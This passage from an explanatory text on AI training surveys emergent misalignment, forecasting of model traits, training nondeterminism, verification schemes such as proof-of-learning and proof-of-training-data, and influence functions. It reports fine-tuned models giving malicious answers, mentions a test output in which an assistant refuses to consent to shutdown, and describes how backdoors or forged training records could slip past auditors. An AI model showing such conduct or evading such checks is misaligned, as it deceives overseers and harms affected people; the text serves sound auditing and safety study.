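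Grokking therefore depends on the settings, and it may be uncommon. *Beyond Progress Measures* (2025) notes that researchers have observed it in only a limited number of classification tasks, though in more than one network design. It would be a mistake to assume that a commercial language model learns everything this way. Progress measures also have a practical limit. Researchers usually derive them from the finished network and then apply them to earlier checkpoints, so an engineer watching the plateau would not have known what to measure.

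### A narrow task and a broad change

Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security vulnerability and no warning about it. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, such as how to make a quick buck. Some of its answers praised Nazis or gave dangerous medical advice, although the training examples contained nothing of the kind. They called this emergent misalignment.

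The frequency depends heavily on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the original rate was 20 percent on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had picked afterwards because the answers were interesting, and 6 percent on 48 questions fixed in advance. The lower figure is the better estimate, and it is still high for a model fine-tuned only on Python.

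Betley and colleagues also trained comparison models. One learned from secure code and did not become misaligned, so fine-tuning on programming was not enough to cause the effect. Another learned from insecure code that users had requested for educational purposes, and it also behaved normally in the original tests. The effect therefore depended on the users' requests as well as the code, and an auditor who scanned only the answers for vulnerabilities would have missed this.

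Wang and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the effect and extended it to bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. When they asked a model trained on wrong advice about cars for ten ways to make money quickly, it listed robbing a bank first. Models trained on correct advice did not change in this way. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than absurd ones, and they are also harder for a reviewer to spot.

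Screening the data for harmful content would not catch every case. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers that expressed unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. The model then gave some misaligned answers to unrelated questions, which did not happen when the answers expressed popular tastes.

### How often it happens, and when

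In 2026, Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the insecure-code experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open-weight models. They trained each open model twice with different seeds, the numbers that fix the random choices in a training run. GPT-4o became misaligned again. Only two of the open models, each with more than 200 billion parameters, did so with both seeds, and three others did so with one. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that Dickson's 2025 study of open-weight models found misaligned answers well under 1 percent of the time. A company that fine-tunes a small model on code may never see the effect.

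Schreiber and Goldstein also saved checkpoints during training. On average, the affected models had learned 93 percent of the coding task before misalignment appeared. In five of seven cases, stopping early avoided misalignment while preserving at least 90 percent of what the model had learned of the task. But progress on the coding task barely correlated with broad misalignment (0.07 on average), so an engineer watching only the coding score would not have known when to stop. The researchers had to test for broad misalignment directly to find the safe checkpoint.

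Early stopping worked much less well for models trained on reckless medical advice. All 12 that Schreiber and Goldstein trained became misaligned on their main test, typically less than 40 percent of the way through training. No checkpoint avoided this while keeping 90 percent of task performance. The test included questions about harm and safety, so it partly measured behaviour close to the task itself. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different learning schedules for one narrow task and found no strong run that combined a similar or lower training loss with better broad behaviour.

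Other remedies looked better at first. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI took a model that had become misaligned through training on insecure code and fine-tuned it on about 120 examples of secure code. It then passed their test almost perfectly. Tan and colleagues added an instruction to the training examples telling the model that it was a malicious, evil assistant, and removed the instruction before testing. This sharply reduced the broad misalignment, and the model still learned to write insecure code. They suggest that the instruction makes the bad answers less surprising, so training changes the model's general behaviour less.

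In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found that such models can still misbehave when a question resembles the training data. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20 percent were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were for harmless dishes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers when the user mentioned being bored on a road trip, but 8.7 percent of its answers were misaligned when the user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip.

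Mixing insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations produced a similar result. When insecure code made up 20 percent of the mixture, GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but the rate rose to 22.3 percent when it was asked to format its answers as Python strings. Models trained first on insecure code and then on 10,000 ordinary conversations also passed the standard test but gave misaligned answers when the prompts contained coding cues. Even the educational comparison was less clear-cut than it had seemed, since GPT-4.1 became misaligned after that training when the questions mentioned an educational purpose.

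A real training set almost always mixes bad examples with a larger number of good ones. Dubiński and colleagues' experiments were small and artificial, but they suggest that passing a test of standard questions is weak evidence of how a model will behave when a user's wording happens to resemble the bad examples. In the rental case, an auditor would have to test the model with formats and phrases from the training data, which requires access to that data.

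The measurements are also open to dispute. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples seemed to repair a misaligned model almost at once, but that this was largely an artefact of differences in answer length. When the researchers evened out the lengths, the models again went through repeated cycles of misalignment and repair.

In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) replaced the usual single misalignment rate with separate scores for eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination and flattery of the user. They tested eight open-weight models on 13 datasets, with 3,202 questions. Models that learned from aligned answers to the same prompts showed almost no change, which supports the view that the effect is real. But models with nearly the same overall rate often misbehaved in different ways. Domingues and colleagues trained each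 combination only once, so some of those differences may be due to chance.

### Competing explanations

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI offer an explanation that follows from the training rule. During pre-training, the model learns to imitate many kinds of character, some of them malicious. Strengthening a malicious character lowers the loss on the fine-tuning data by making bad advice about cars more probable, but it also makes the character's other behaviour more probable. The team found a pattern of internal activity that becomes active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding this pattern to the original GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from misaligned models suppressed the misaligned behaviour.

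Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, obtained similar results in four open-weight models. When they strengthened a single pattern, they saw misalignment rates of up to 62 percent. They linked these patterns to stories about villains and domination in a sample of pre-training text. If they are right, the behaviour that appeared after fine-tuning on code came partly from web pages used much earlier, in pre-training.

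*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) argues instead that narrow fine-tuning erodes the safety training a model already has. Schreiber and Goldstein's results give this some support, because models that were better aligned at the start deteriorated more. However, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found the effect just as clearly in a version of GPT-4o that had never been trained to refuse harmful requests, so the erosion of safety training can't be the whole explanation.

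Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the idea that the model takes on an evil character. When they rewrote training examples in another format but kept the content, for example by turning bad medical advice into code, misalignment fell by about half on average. They also extracted an internal pattern associated with misalignment from a model trained on insecure code. Removing that pattern from a model trained on bad medical advice made that model more misaligned, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that both models share one evil character.

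Domingues and colleagues point out that supporters of each explanation have used different data, models and training methods, so nobody can yet test the explanations against one another. They conclude that the question of why narrow fine-tuning generalises so broadly "remains open".

### What developers can forecast

Training is predictable in some respects. Developers routinely use scaling laws, equations that forecast a model's average loss from its size and the amount of training data. A common form is

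*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

where *N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the amount of data, and developers estimate the other constants from smaller runs. Such equations predict average loss well, which is why a company can commit a large budget to a run before it starts.

A model's average loss can hide a large change on a small share of passages. If the loss doubled on one passage in 10,000 and stayed the same on the others, the average would rise by 0.01 percent, assuming the affected passages had typical loss to begin with. No engineer would notice that rise on a dashboard, even if every affected passage was a tenancy application.

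Forecasts of particular behaviour are newer and less reliable. Li and colleagues used the original model's internal activity, before fine-tuning, to measure how close 822 prompts were to the fine-tuning data. The closer a prompt was, the more malicious the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be. The correlation between distance and malice averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, using the best-performing layer of each model, though the relationship held in many layers. Zhang and colleagues also found that activity before fine-tuning could predict alignment scores afterwards. Such a measure ranks prompts, so a developer could use it to decide which questions to test first, but it does not show whether a given dataset is safe.

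The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how researchers compute a persona vector for a trait such as flattery. They start with a description of the trait and collect the model's internal activity when it shows the trait and when it doesn't. The vector is the difference between the average activity in the two cases. Developers can use it to monitor the trait in a model, or to strengthen or weaken it without retraining.

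Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, used a related method to predict a model's traits from its training data. They averaged the internal activity that a dataset produced in the model before fine-tuning, added this average to the model's activity while it answered questions, and recorded how the answers changed. The datasets looked harmless, and neither keyword searches nor GPT-4o could detect the preferences that training on them would produce. The table gives the percentage of answers in which the model Qwen3-14B named each favourite.

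| Favourite | Before fine-tuning | Forecast | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4 | 25.8 | 30.0 |
| The UK | 5.4 | 13.0 | 11.2 |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4 | 22.0 | 98.4 |
| New York City | 75.8 | 83.0 | 3.4 |

The forecasts for pandas and the UK were close. The forecast for Reagan had the right direction but missed most of the change, and the forecast for New York City had the wrong direction. Fine-tuning on ordinary data also made the preference for New York fall to 0.8 percent, so the dataset meant to encourage that preference may have had little to do with the fall. Wang and Xu's team tried several strengths for the added activity and reported the best result, so a developer who doesn't yet know the results of fine-tuning might make less accurate forecasts. The method took much less computing time than fine-tuning, which makes it useful as an early warning, but not as a substitute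 for testing the finished model.

All these forecasts start with a behaviour that somebody has already thought of. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026), a study of how traits pass between models through innocuous-looking data, examined screens that would work even if nobody had named the trait in advance. One measure seemed to predict which traits would transfer in a small, hand-picked set, but it failed on a fairer sample. The study reports that no such screen has yet been validated on real models before training. According to Li and colleagues, Betley's team discovered emergent misalignment by accident, so nobody could have named that behaviour for a screen beforehand.

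## Why a training run is hard to replay or verify

Forecasts of a model's behaviour are weak, so an auditor might prefer to check the training afterwards. Suppose the supplier of the rental model states that it used licensed text and 40,000 worked examples of tenancy decisions, and no lists of evicted tenants. The auditor could rerun the training on those materials and see whether it produces the same model. If that is impossible, the auditor could look for evidence that the stated procedure produced the parameters the supplier sells. Either way, the auditor must know the procedure, which is seldom a single run with a single set of settings.

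### The history behind a released model

In 2022 Meta released OPT-175B, a language model with 175 billion parameters, and published the logbook its engineers kept during training. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) reports that the team trained the model on 992 GPUs, which are specialised chips. Over two months, hardware failures led to at least 35 manual restarts and, by the team's estimate, more than 70 automatic ones. In a manual restart, the engineers paused the run, looked for faulty machines, removed them and resumed from the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the parameters.

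Sometimes the loss rose sharply instead of falling. Meta's engineers then went back to an earlier checkpoint, lowered the learning rate and tried again, choosing restart points from which the model's internal activity seemed likely to stabilize. Early in the run, they also lowered the limit on gradient size from 1.0 to 0.3. They tried a simpler update rule but dropped it when progress stalled, and they switched to a newer version of the training software partway through. An auditor who ran the original settings from start to finish would therefore be repeating a procedure that the engineers had abandoned.

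Other large runs had similar trouble. According to *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026), the loss of Google's PaLM model spiked roughly twenty times during training, and the team recovered by restarting from an earlier checkpoint and skipping some batches of data. So a list of PaLM's training data would include text that the final model never learned from. *LLM360 K2* (2025), the report on an open model with 65 billion parameters, describes hardware problems almost every week on a cluster of 480 GPUs, where one failed chip forced the whole job to restart.

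Few developers publish notes as detailed as Meta's. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), on another family of language models, cites the OPT logbook as a rare case of a team releasing a complete daily record of its problems.

Even a good logbook covers mainly the run itself, but developers make some of the most important decisions between runs. Zhang and colleagues at Meta left out parts of the Pile, a public collection of text, that seemed to make training unstable in a much smaller, 1.3-billion-parameter model. They left out other parts that they judged unsuitable, without giving the reasons. An automatic log of the 175-billion-parameter run would list the remaining text but not the trial that helped determine the selection. Likewise, if the rental supplier trained five versions and released the one that landlords liked best, that choice may have affected applicants more than any training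 step did, yet it might be recorded only in a chat message.

A model can also derive from several earlier models. Developers sometimes merge checkpoints by averaging their parameters, which yields a model that no training step produced. They also use earlier models to write training examples or to grade answers in post-training. To rerun such a stage, an auditor needs the exact version of the earlier model that the developer used, and understanding the stage also requires that model's history. If another company supplied the grading model and has since withdrawn it, nobody outside that company can repeat the stage.

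### The same sum in a different order

Even if the supplier kept everything, including each restart and each grader, a rerun would probably still end with different parameters because of how computers add.

On an ordinary computer, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. The machine stores a limited number of digits and rounds after each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the result. A GPU adds thousands of numbers by dividing them among many small processors and combining the partial sums. Another type of GPU has a different number of processors, so the software divides the work differently and the last digits change.

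The effect occurs even when a finished model answers a question. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), Thinking Machines Lab gave a version of the open-weight model Qwen3 the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at a temperature of zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 word-pieces. Then 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City", and the texts diverged further from there.

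Thinking Machines Lab found that a model can answer the same question differently mainly because the number of other users on the server changes. The server handles requests in batches, and the software splits up its sums differently for large and small batches, which can change the result. Many engineers had blamed processors that finish their work in an unpredictable order. That hardly matters when a model answers questions, since a GPU that repeats the same multiplication on the same data gets exactly the same result.

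The company rewrote the relevant operations to add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, and all 1,000 answers were then identical. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, a job that had taken 26 seconds took 55 with the new operations and 42 after some improvement. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports a later version with an average slowdown of about 34 percent, compared with 61.5 percent for the company's improved version. The later version also lets users set a seed for each request, so that randomly sampled answers can be repeated too.

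A mismatch between the rental agency's log and a rerun therefore doesn't prove that somebody altered the log. Rounding won't turn a probability of 0.62 into 0.31, so it can change a one-word verdict only when the top two answers are almost tied. Longer outputs are more likely to change. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that batch size, the number of GPUs and the GPU version can all change a model's responses. The problem is worst in reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, because a small early difference can change the steps that follow. An auditor who wants exact replay should ask the agency to use fixed-order operations from the start and to record the hardware and software versions, since fixed-order operations may still give different results on another GPU.

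### How far two runs drift apart

In training, a rounding difference in one step carries over into all the steps that follow. In *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), Jia, Yaghini and colleagues measured the effect on image classifiers by repeating a run with the same starting parameters, data order and settings. For a small classifier with ten categories, the final parameters of the original and the rerun were about 96 percent as far apart as those of two models trained independently from different starting points. Software settings that remove some of the randomness cut this to 57 percent, but they slowed training considerably and lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point. On a larger classifier, the settings did not help.

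Parameters can differ a good deal without much difference in behaviour, so these figures don't show that the rerun would treat anyone differently, though other evidence suggests it would. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, note that models trained on different types of GPU can have similar overall accuracy and still make very different predictions. In their tests, changing the order of the training data made the models diverge more than changing the hardware did. The random seed usually sets that order, and in Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments, three open models became broadly misaligned with one seed but not with the other. An auditor whose rerun produces a well-behaved model therefore learns rather little about the model the supplier released.

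Reinforcement learning is even more sensitive because the model trains on text it generates, and a rounding difference can change that text. Thinking Machines Lab trained a model on mathematics problems using one program to generate answers and another, which rounded differently, to adjust the parameters. Without a statistical correction for the mismatch, the model's reward collapsed partway through the run. When the company made the two programs' numerical results match exactly, training went smoothly without the correction.

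### Why auditors see samples

An auditor who can't reproduce the whole run could try to inspect it step by step. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 GB. Saving a copy after each of a million training steps would require 140 petabytes of storage.

A copy of the parameters isn't enough to resume training properly. The update rule Meta used for OPT also keeps two running averages for each parameter, which the team stored at four bytes per number. For a 70-billion-parameter model, these averages would add 560 GB to every checkpoint, bringing the total for all checkpoints to 700 petabytes.

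Developers save far fewer checkpoints than there are training steps. *LLM360 K2* reports saving 360, which is a lot by the standards of the field. At two bytes per parameter, these would take up about 47 terabytes, without the optimizer's running averages. Auditors who receive them would still see the model only once every few hundred or few thousand steps, and would have to trust the developer's account of the steps in between or recompute them.

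### Rerunning a few intervals

Jia and colleagues proposed recomputing only some of the training steps. Their full reruns ended far from the original model, but a rerun of a single step differed from the original by only about 0.1 percent of the distance between unrelated models. A verifier can therefore start from a saved checkpoint, repeat a short stretch of training and expect to end close to the next checkpoint.

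In a scheme called proof-of-learning, the developer saves the parameters at regular intervals. For each step, the developer also records the settings, which examples were in the batch, and a hash of those examples. A hash is a short fingerprint of data that changes completely if even one character of the data changes. The developer encrypts the record for the verifier, signs it and publishes it with a timestamp, so that nobody can rewrite it later unnoticed. A developer with private data can publish only the hashes and hand over particular examples when the verifier asks.

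The verifier first checks the model's starting parameters. If the developer claims they were random, a statistical test checks whether they look random. The test is fairly sensitive, since the ten-category classifier failed it after an average of seven training steps. If training started from an existing model, that model needs its own proof, and so does any model before it. The chances of passing these proofs multiply, so an honest developer with a 95 percent chance of passing each of three would pass all three only 86 percent of the time.

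The verifier then reruns the intervals in which the parameters moved furthest and accepts the proof if each result lands within a set tolerance of the recorded checkpoint. It checks these intervals because a forger trying to reach a stolen model's parameters with little computation would have to make larger jumps than honest training usually does.

If a training run has a million steps and saves a checkpoint every 1,000, rerunning ten of the intervals between checkpoints takes 1 percent of the compute used for the original training. If the developer cheated in 100 of the 1,000 intervals, ten chosen at random would include at least one of them about 65 percent of the time. If the developer cheated in only one, the chance would be 1 percent. Choosing the intervals in which the model's weights changed most improves these odds only if the cheating produced large changes.

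Proof-of-learning has a more basic weakness as an audit tool. Jia and colleagues designed it mainly to settle who owns a model, so they wanted forgery to take at least as much work as honest training. That deters a thief, but a developer who wants to hide a forbidden dataset may be quite willing to do more work. The verifier also has to allow for rounding differences, and Srivastava and colleagues report that later researchers showed forged records can pass within that allowance.

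### Tying a model to its data

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) sets a harder goal, called proof-of-training-data. Even a developer with plenty of computing power should not be able to pass off a false dataset as the real one.

Before training, the developer hashes every item in the dataset and combines the hashes into a single seed. The seed fixes the random starting parameters and the order in which the model sees the data. If the developer later presents a different dataset, its hashes will give a different seed and order, so the saved checkpoints won't match that dataset. The developer also can't arrange the data to steer the model towards parameters chosen beforehand.

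The verifier then makes use of the fact that a model is temporarily better at predicting text it has just seen. For a piece of text *d* and a checkpoint *W*, Choi and colleagues define

*M*(*d*, *W*) = average loss on held-back text − loss on *d*

A high value means the model predicts *d* better than comparable text it has not trained on. The value should jump at the first checkpoint after the model trained on *d*, then fade. The verifier takes 1 percent of the examples from each interval and checks that the timing of the jumps matches the developer's records.

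The team tried this on GPT-2, a small language model with 124 million parameters, and simulated several frauds. In one, the developer joined two separate runs to hide the early part of the second. In another, the developer invented checkpoints to disguise the join, and in a third, the developer claimed to have used data that the model never saw. The tests flagged all of these. They could not detect undisclosed data, because the verifier has no sample of it to test. To find such data, the verifier has to retrain the suspicious intervals. In the experiments, retraining revealed an addition of 5 percent computer code to a single interval.

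The new tests use about 1.3 percent as much compute as the original training, not counting the retraining. The developer must also hand over data, code and parameters, and the verifier needs hardware that can repeat parts of the run.

Choi and colleagues call their tests an opening proposal and do not claim to have proved them secure. The tests can miss small direct edits to the parameters and small additions of data, such as a copyrighted book or the handful of examples that plant a backdoor (a hidden trigger for bad behaviour). In the rental case, a list of evicted tenants might take up a few megabytes among terabytes of text, so the supplier could add it with a fair chance of passing the tests. The scheme also doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, because the developer can't hash data that the model hasn't generated yet.

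### Replaying every step exactly

Srivastava and colleagues removed the need for a tolerance. In their scheme, the auditor repeats the entire run and should get exactly the same parameters, even on a different type of GPU.

The trainer's and auditor's machines calculate with more digits than the final model needs and round the result after each layer of the network. This usually removes the differences between their results. Occasionally, a value lies so close to a rounding boundary that the machines round it differently. If they were rounding to whole numbers, for example, the trainer's machine might compute 2.50001 and round up to 3, while the auditor's computes 2.49999 and rounds down to 2. The trainer therefore logs which way it rounded whenever a value falls near a boundary, and the auditor rounds the same way. In the experiments, the auditor needed to correct only about 20 to 25 values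 per training step.

Because the parameters now match exactly, the trainer can keep a hash of each checkpoint instead of the checkpoint itself. A hash takes 32 bytes, so a million of them need 32 megabytes, compared with 140 petabytes for the full copies of a 70-billion-parameter model. The trainer combines the hashes in pairs, then does the same with the results, until a single hash represents the whole run. If the auditor's final hash matches, the training was as stated. If it doesn't, the two parties compare hashes at the midpoint of the run, then at the midpoint of the half where the disagreement began, and so on. With a million checkpoints, they find the first point of disagreement after about 20 comparisons. A judge then needs to rerun only that interval to decide who is right.

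The scheme worked across three types of GPU, for an image classifier with 23 million parameters trained from scratch and for fine-tuning GPT-2. Training took the developer 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual, and the audit took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. The rounding logs are a bigger burden, at about 20 megabytes per step for GPT-2 after compression, with only 512 word-pieces in each batch. At that rate, training on a trillion word-pieces would produce about 39 petabytes of logs, even for a model that small. Developers train every large model across many machines, a case that Srivastava and colleagues left to future work.

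The scheme also requires a lot of computing power, because the auditor has to repeat the whole training run. Choi and colleagues observe that a government that checked every developer by full retraining would need as much computing power as all the developers combined.

In principle, a cryptographic proof would spare the auditor this work. The developer would produce a mathematical certificate of correct training that anyone could check quickly. But the certificate is slow to produce. One system that Srivastava and colleagues describe took 22 minutes for a single training step on a network of 10 million parameters, so a million steps would take more than 40 years. Chips with a sealed environment that certifies its own calculations are much faster, but an attacker who extracts the secret key from a single chip can undermine the guarantee.

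*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists scaling proof-of-learning and making it resistant to forgery as unsolved problems. Deterministic software has improved since then, and LMSYS has used it in reinforcement learning experiments. If it works at full scale, an auditor could regenerate the text a model produced during training, which would help with the stage that proof-of-training-data cannot cover. For now, an auditor of a large commercial model can realistically recheck only selected intervals of the training run, with the developer's cooperation, and has no proof that the rest went as the developer stated.

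### What a fully open release adds

Some developers publish enough material for outsiders to examine a training run without the developer's cooperation. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, published the checkpoints of its Pythia models and the exact order of the training data. Choi and colleagues could therefore run their memory test on models of up to a billion parameters that they had not trained themselves. The K2 team calls its release "360-open-source". The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) publishes the parameters, training data, code and intermediate checkpoints of its OLMo language models.

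With such a release, an outsider can search the data for a list of evicted tenants, rerun an interval of the training, or test each checkpoint to see when a behaviour first appeared. The outsider then depends much less on the company's assurances, though somebody still has to pay for the computing. The published files don't show whether the team tried and rejected other versions, or why it preferred one data mixture to another, unless the team wrote that down.

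An outsider also cannot tell from the files what caused a behaviour. Suppose the rental supplier published everything, and the auditor found that the model began to mark down blank rental histories between two consecutive checkpoints. If training covered a trillion word-pieces and the supplier saved 360 checkpoints at even intervals, the model would have trained on about 2.8 billion word-pieces between those two. Any of them could have caused the change, or the model may have reached a point where almost any text about tenants would have caused it.

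## Tracing an output back to the training data

To narrow down those 2.8 billion word-pieces, the auditor would need training data attribution, an estimate of which training examples were responsible for an output. NIST recommends attribution partly because it helps with accountability. If the rental supplier could show that the model learned from a landlords' forum to treat blank rental histories as a bad sign, the auditor would know what to remove and whom to ask about it.

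### Remove, retrain, compare

In the ideal test, the supplier removes one document from the training data, trains the model again with the same settings, and compares the two models' results for the same applicant. If the probability of "Refuse" is 0.80 with the document and 0.79 without it, the document contributed 0.01. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) notes that this test usually takes far too much computation. Testing each of a billion documents would take a billion extra training runs, or about 2.7 million years at one run a day.

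Even an auditor with unlimited computing power would have trouble interpreting the results. Repeated runs give different results, so a difference of 0.01 might be chance, and the auditor would have to repeat each run several times and average the results. Removing one document at a time can also hide the effect of a group. If ten websites carry the same advice to landlords, removing any one copy may change nothing, even though the ten together caused the refusal.

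### The influence function

Statisticians developed a shortcut in the 1970s, and Koh and Liang adapted it to deep learning in 2017. The influence function estimates what would happen if a training example counted very slightly more or less, then assumes that the effect grows in a straight line until the example is gone. For a training example *z* and a test example *q*, such as the refusal under investigation, the formula is

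*I*(*z*, *q*) = −∇*L*(*q*)ᵀ × *H*⁻¹ × ∇*L*(*z*)

The last part, ∇*L*(*z*), is the gradient of the loss on the training example, the push that this example gives each parameter. *H* is the Hessian, a table of how the slope of the average training loss changes as the parameters move. Its inverse, *H*⁻¹, converts the push into a movement. Where the loss curves steeply, the rest of the data keeps the parameters almost in place, but where it is nearly flat, the same push moves them a long way. The first part, ∇*L*(*q*), is the gradient of the test loss, which measures how much that movement affects the output in question. The minus sign is the same as in the rule for a training step.

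The result is the effect of giving the example more weight. The auditor multiplies this result by −1/*N* to estimate the effect of removing the example from a dataset of *N* examples.

For example, suppose a model has a single parameter, a number fitted to the data points 2, 4 and 9. If the loss on each point is half the squared distance from that number, the best fit is the mean, 5. Refitting the model without the 9 changes the number to 3, the mean of 2 and 4.

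The influence function estimates the new mean without refitting. The gradient of the loss on the 9 is 5 − 9 = −4, and the Hessian is 1, so giving the 9 more weight moves the mean at a rate of −1 × (−4) = 4. Removing the 9 means multiplying this rate by −1/3, which gives a change of −1.33 and an estimated new mean of 3.67. The estimated change is in the right direction but is only two thirds of the real change, because the linear estimate doesn't account for how the pull of the remaining data changes as the 9 loses weight.

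The auditor uses the test gradient to study a particular output. If the test value is 6, its gradient is 5 − 6 = −1, and the formula gives −(−1) × 1 × (−4) = −4. Multiplying by −1/3 predicts that removing the 9 will raise the test loss by 1.33. The loss actually rises by 4, from 0.5 to 4.5.

In this toy case, the error shrinks as the dataset grows. For a mean of *N* numbers, the estimate captures (*N* − 1)/*N* of the true movement, so with a million numbers it would be almost exact. Language models have plenty of training data, but applying the estimate to them raises other problems.

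### Influence functions on models with billions of parameters

The Hessian has a row and a column for every parameter, so for a model with 52 billion parameters it has about 2.7 × 10^21 entries and is too large to store or invert. Before 2023, the largest models on which researchers had used influence functions were image models with 300 million parameters. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to four language models with 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters.

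Grosse and colleagues replaced the Hessian with an approximation called EK-FAC. It treats each layer separately and describes its curvature with two much smaller tables, one for the activity entering the layer and one for the error signals coming back, plus a correction to their combined scale. They applied EK-FAC to only some of each model's layers. In their tests, it was about as accurate as the older method and orders of magnitude faster when they had several outputs to trace.

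The researchers also needed the gradient of every training passage they wanted to score. To reduce computation, they either searched only passages that shared distinctive words with the output, or computed each passage's gradient once and used it for dozens of outputs. For most of the study they scanned at least 10 million passages of 512 word-pieces each, a fraction of the training data, so they probably missed some passages that were more influential than the ones they found.

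In one test output, an AI assistant refused to consent to being shut down. For the smallest model, the most influential training passages had little to do with the subject. One was a history of Anglican bishops in colonial America that happened to contain the word "existing". For the largest model, the top passage came from a science fiction novel in which a ship's computer pleads with the crew to stay, and the next described a man close to death in a desert. These passages shared few words with the output but had a similar theme. Larger models consistently showed this more abstract pattern, including across languages.

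The influence was also spread across many passages. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1 percent of passages accounted for 12 to 52 percent of the total positive influence, depending on the output. An influence of 1 would mean that adding another copy of the passage multiplied the output's probability by about 2.7. Values above 0.1 were rare, and in the eight cases that Grosse and colleagues plotted, no passage reached 1. An auditor who applied this method to the rental refusal should therefore expect to find many passages that each contributed a little, and probably no single passage that accounts for the refusal.

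Word order mattered more than the researchers expected. A passage had significant influence only if phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the answer. If the rental model behaves similarly, a web page that mentions a missing rental history and then a refusal could make refusals more likely, while a page with the same phrases in reverse order would have almost no influence.

The study covered models that had been pre-trained but not post-trained. As Grosse and colleagues explain, their results concern why a model could give an answer before post-training, not why the finished assistant gave that answer over another. A refused tenant needs the second explanation, of why the assistant answered "Refuse" rather than "Approve".

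### Do the estimates match retraining?

In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) compared influence estimates with actual retraining. They began with a tiny network that classified iris flowers, for which they could compute the Hessian exactly. When they trained it with weight decay, the estimates ranked the training examples almost exactly as retraining did, with a correlation of 0.97. Without weight decay, the correlation fell to about 0.51. Widening the network's layer from 8 units to 50 lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and it was also lower for deeper networks. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the retraining results were themselves too noisy to be a reliable check on the estimates.

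Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, replied that the check may be at fault. After removing an example, researchers usually save time by continuing training from the existing parameters instead of starting again. They found that a larger network's loss could jump sharply during this extra training, a sign that the network had left its earlier solution. The comparison then measured much more than the effect of removing the example. When Epifano and colleagues repeated the iris experiment 50 times, they found no significant effect of network width or depth.

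Their reply helps less with large models, because on bigger image datasets the estimates became much worse as the number of parameters grew, as Basu and colleagues had also found. Epifano and colleagues also showed that a good correlation can be misleading. Two networks both had a correlation of 0.85, but the estimated changes matched the real ones in only one of them.

Bae and colleagues, a team that included Grosse, offered a different explanation in 2022. As Grosse and colleagues describe that work, the classical formula assumes that training has reached a single best set of parameters. But a neural network usually has many equally good sets, and developers stop training before it reaches any of them. Bae and colleagues found that these two facts caused most of the disagreement between the formula's estimates and the results of retraining.

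They concluded that influence functions estimate something slightly different. The calculation starts from the finished model and estimates the effect of adjusting it to fit one example slightly better or worse, while keeping its other outputs and its parameters close to what they were. An auditor wants to know whether the model would have refused the tenant if the supplier had never used the landlords' forum, but the influence function estimates whether the finished model would refuse her if it were adjusted to fit the forum slightly less well. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), which uses influence functions to study how models learn grammar, accepts this interpretation for neural networks.

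The two questions can have different answers if the forum helped form a mechanism early in training and later text kept it in place. Grosse and colleagues expect their method to miss such changes, including the reorganisation that occurs in grokking. They also checked their estimates against the adjusted-model question, not full retraining, so the close agreement they report does not settle the auditor's question.

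### A test with the answer known in advance

Later teams asked whether the method finds the documents that state a fact. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) reports that when Ruis and colleagues (2025) traced factual answers in models with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, documents supporting the fact were among the 500 most influential in only 30 to 55 percent of cases. Chang and colleagues (2025) built a faster method, TrackStar, but it was worse at finding such documents than BM25, a standard formula for keyword search. Two newer methods, MAGIC and SOURCE, are meant to give estimates closer to those from real retraining, but they are hard to use for many outputs at once.

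None of this showed whether the model had learned the fact from those documents. Sindlinger and colleagues therefore trained small language models in pairs, one on a full set of text and the other on the same text with all sentences containing a certain grammatical pattern or fact removed. They kept only the test questions that the first model got right and the second got wrong. The removed sentences had evidently made the difference on these questions, so a good attribution method should find them.

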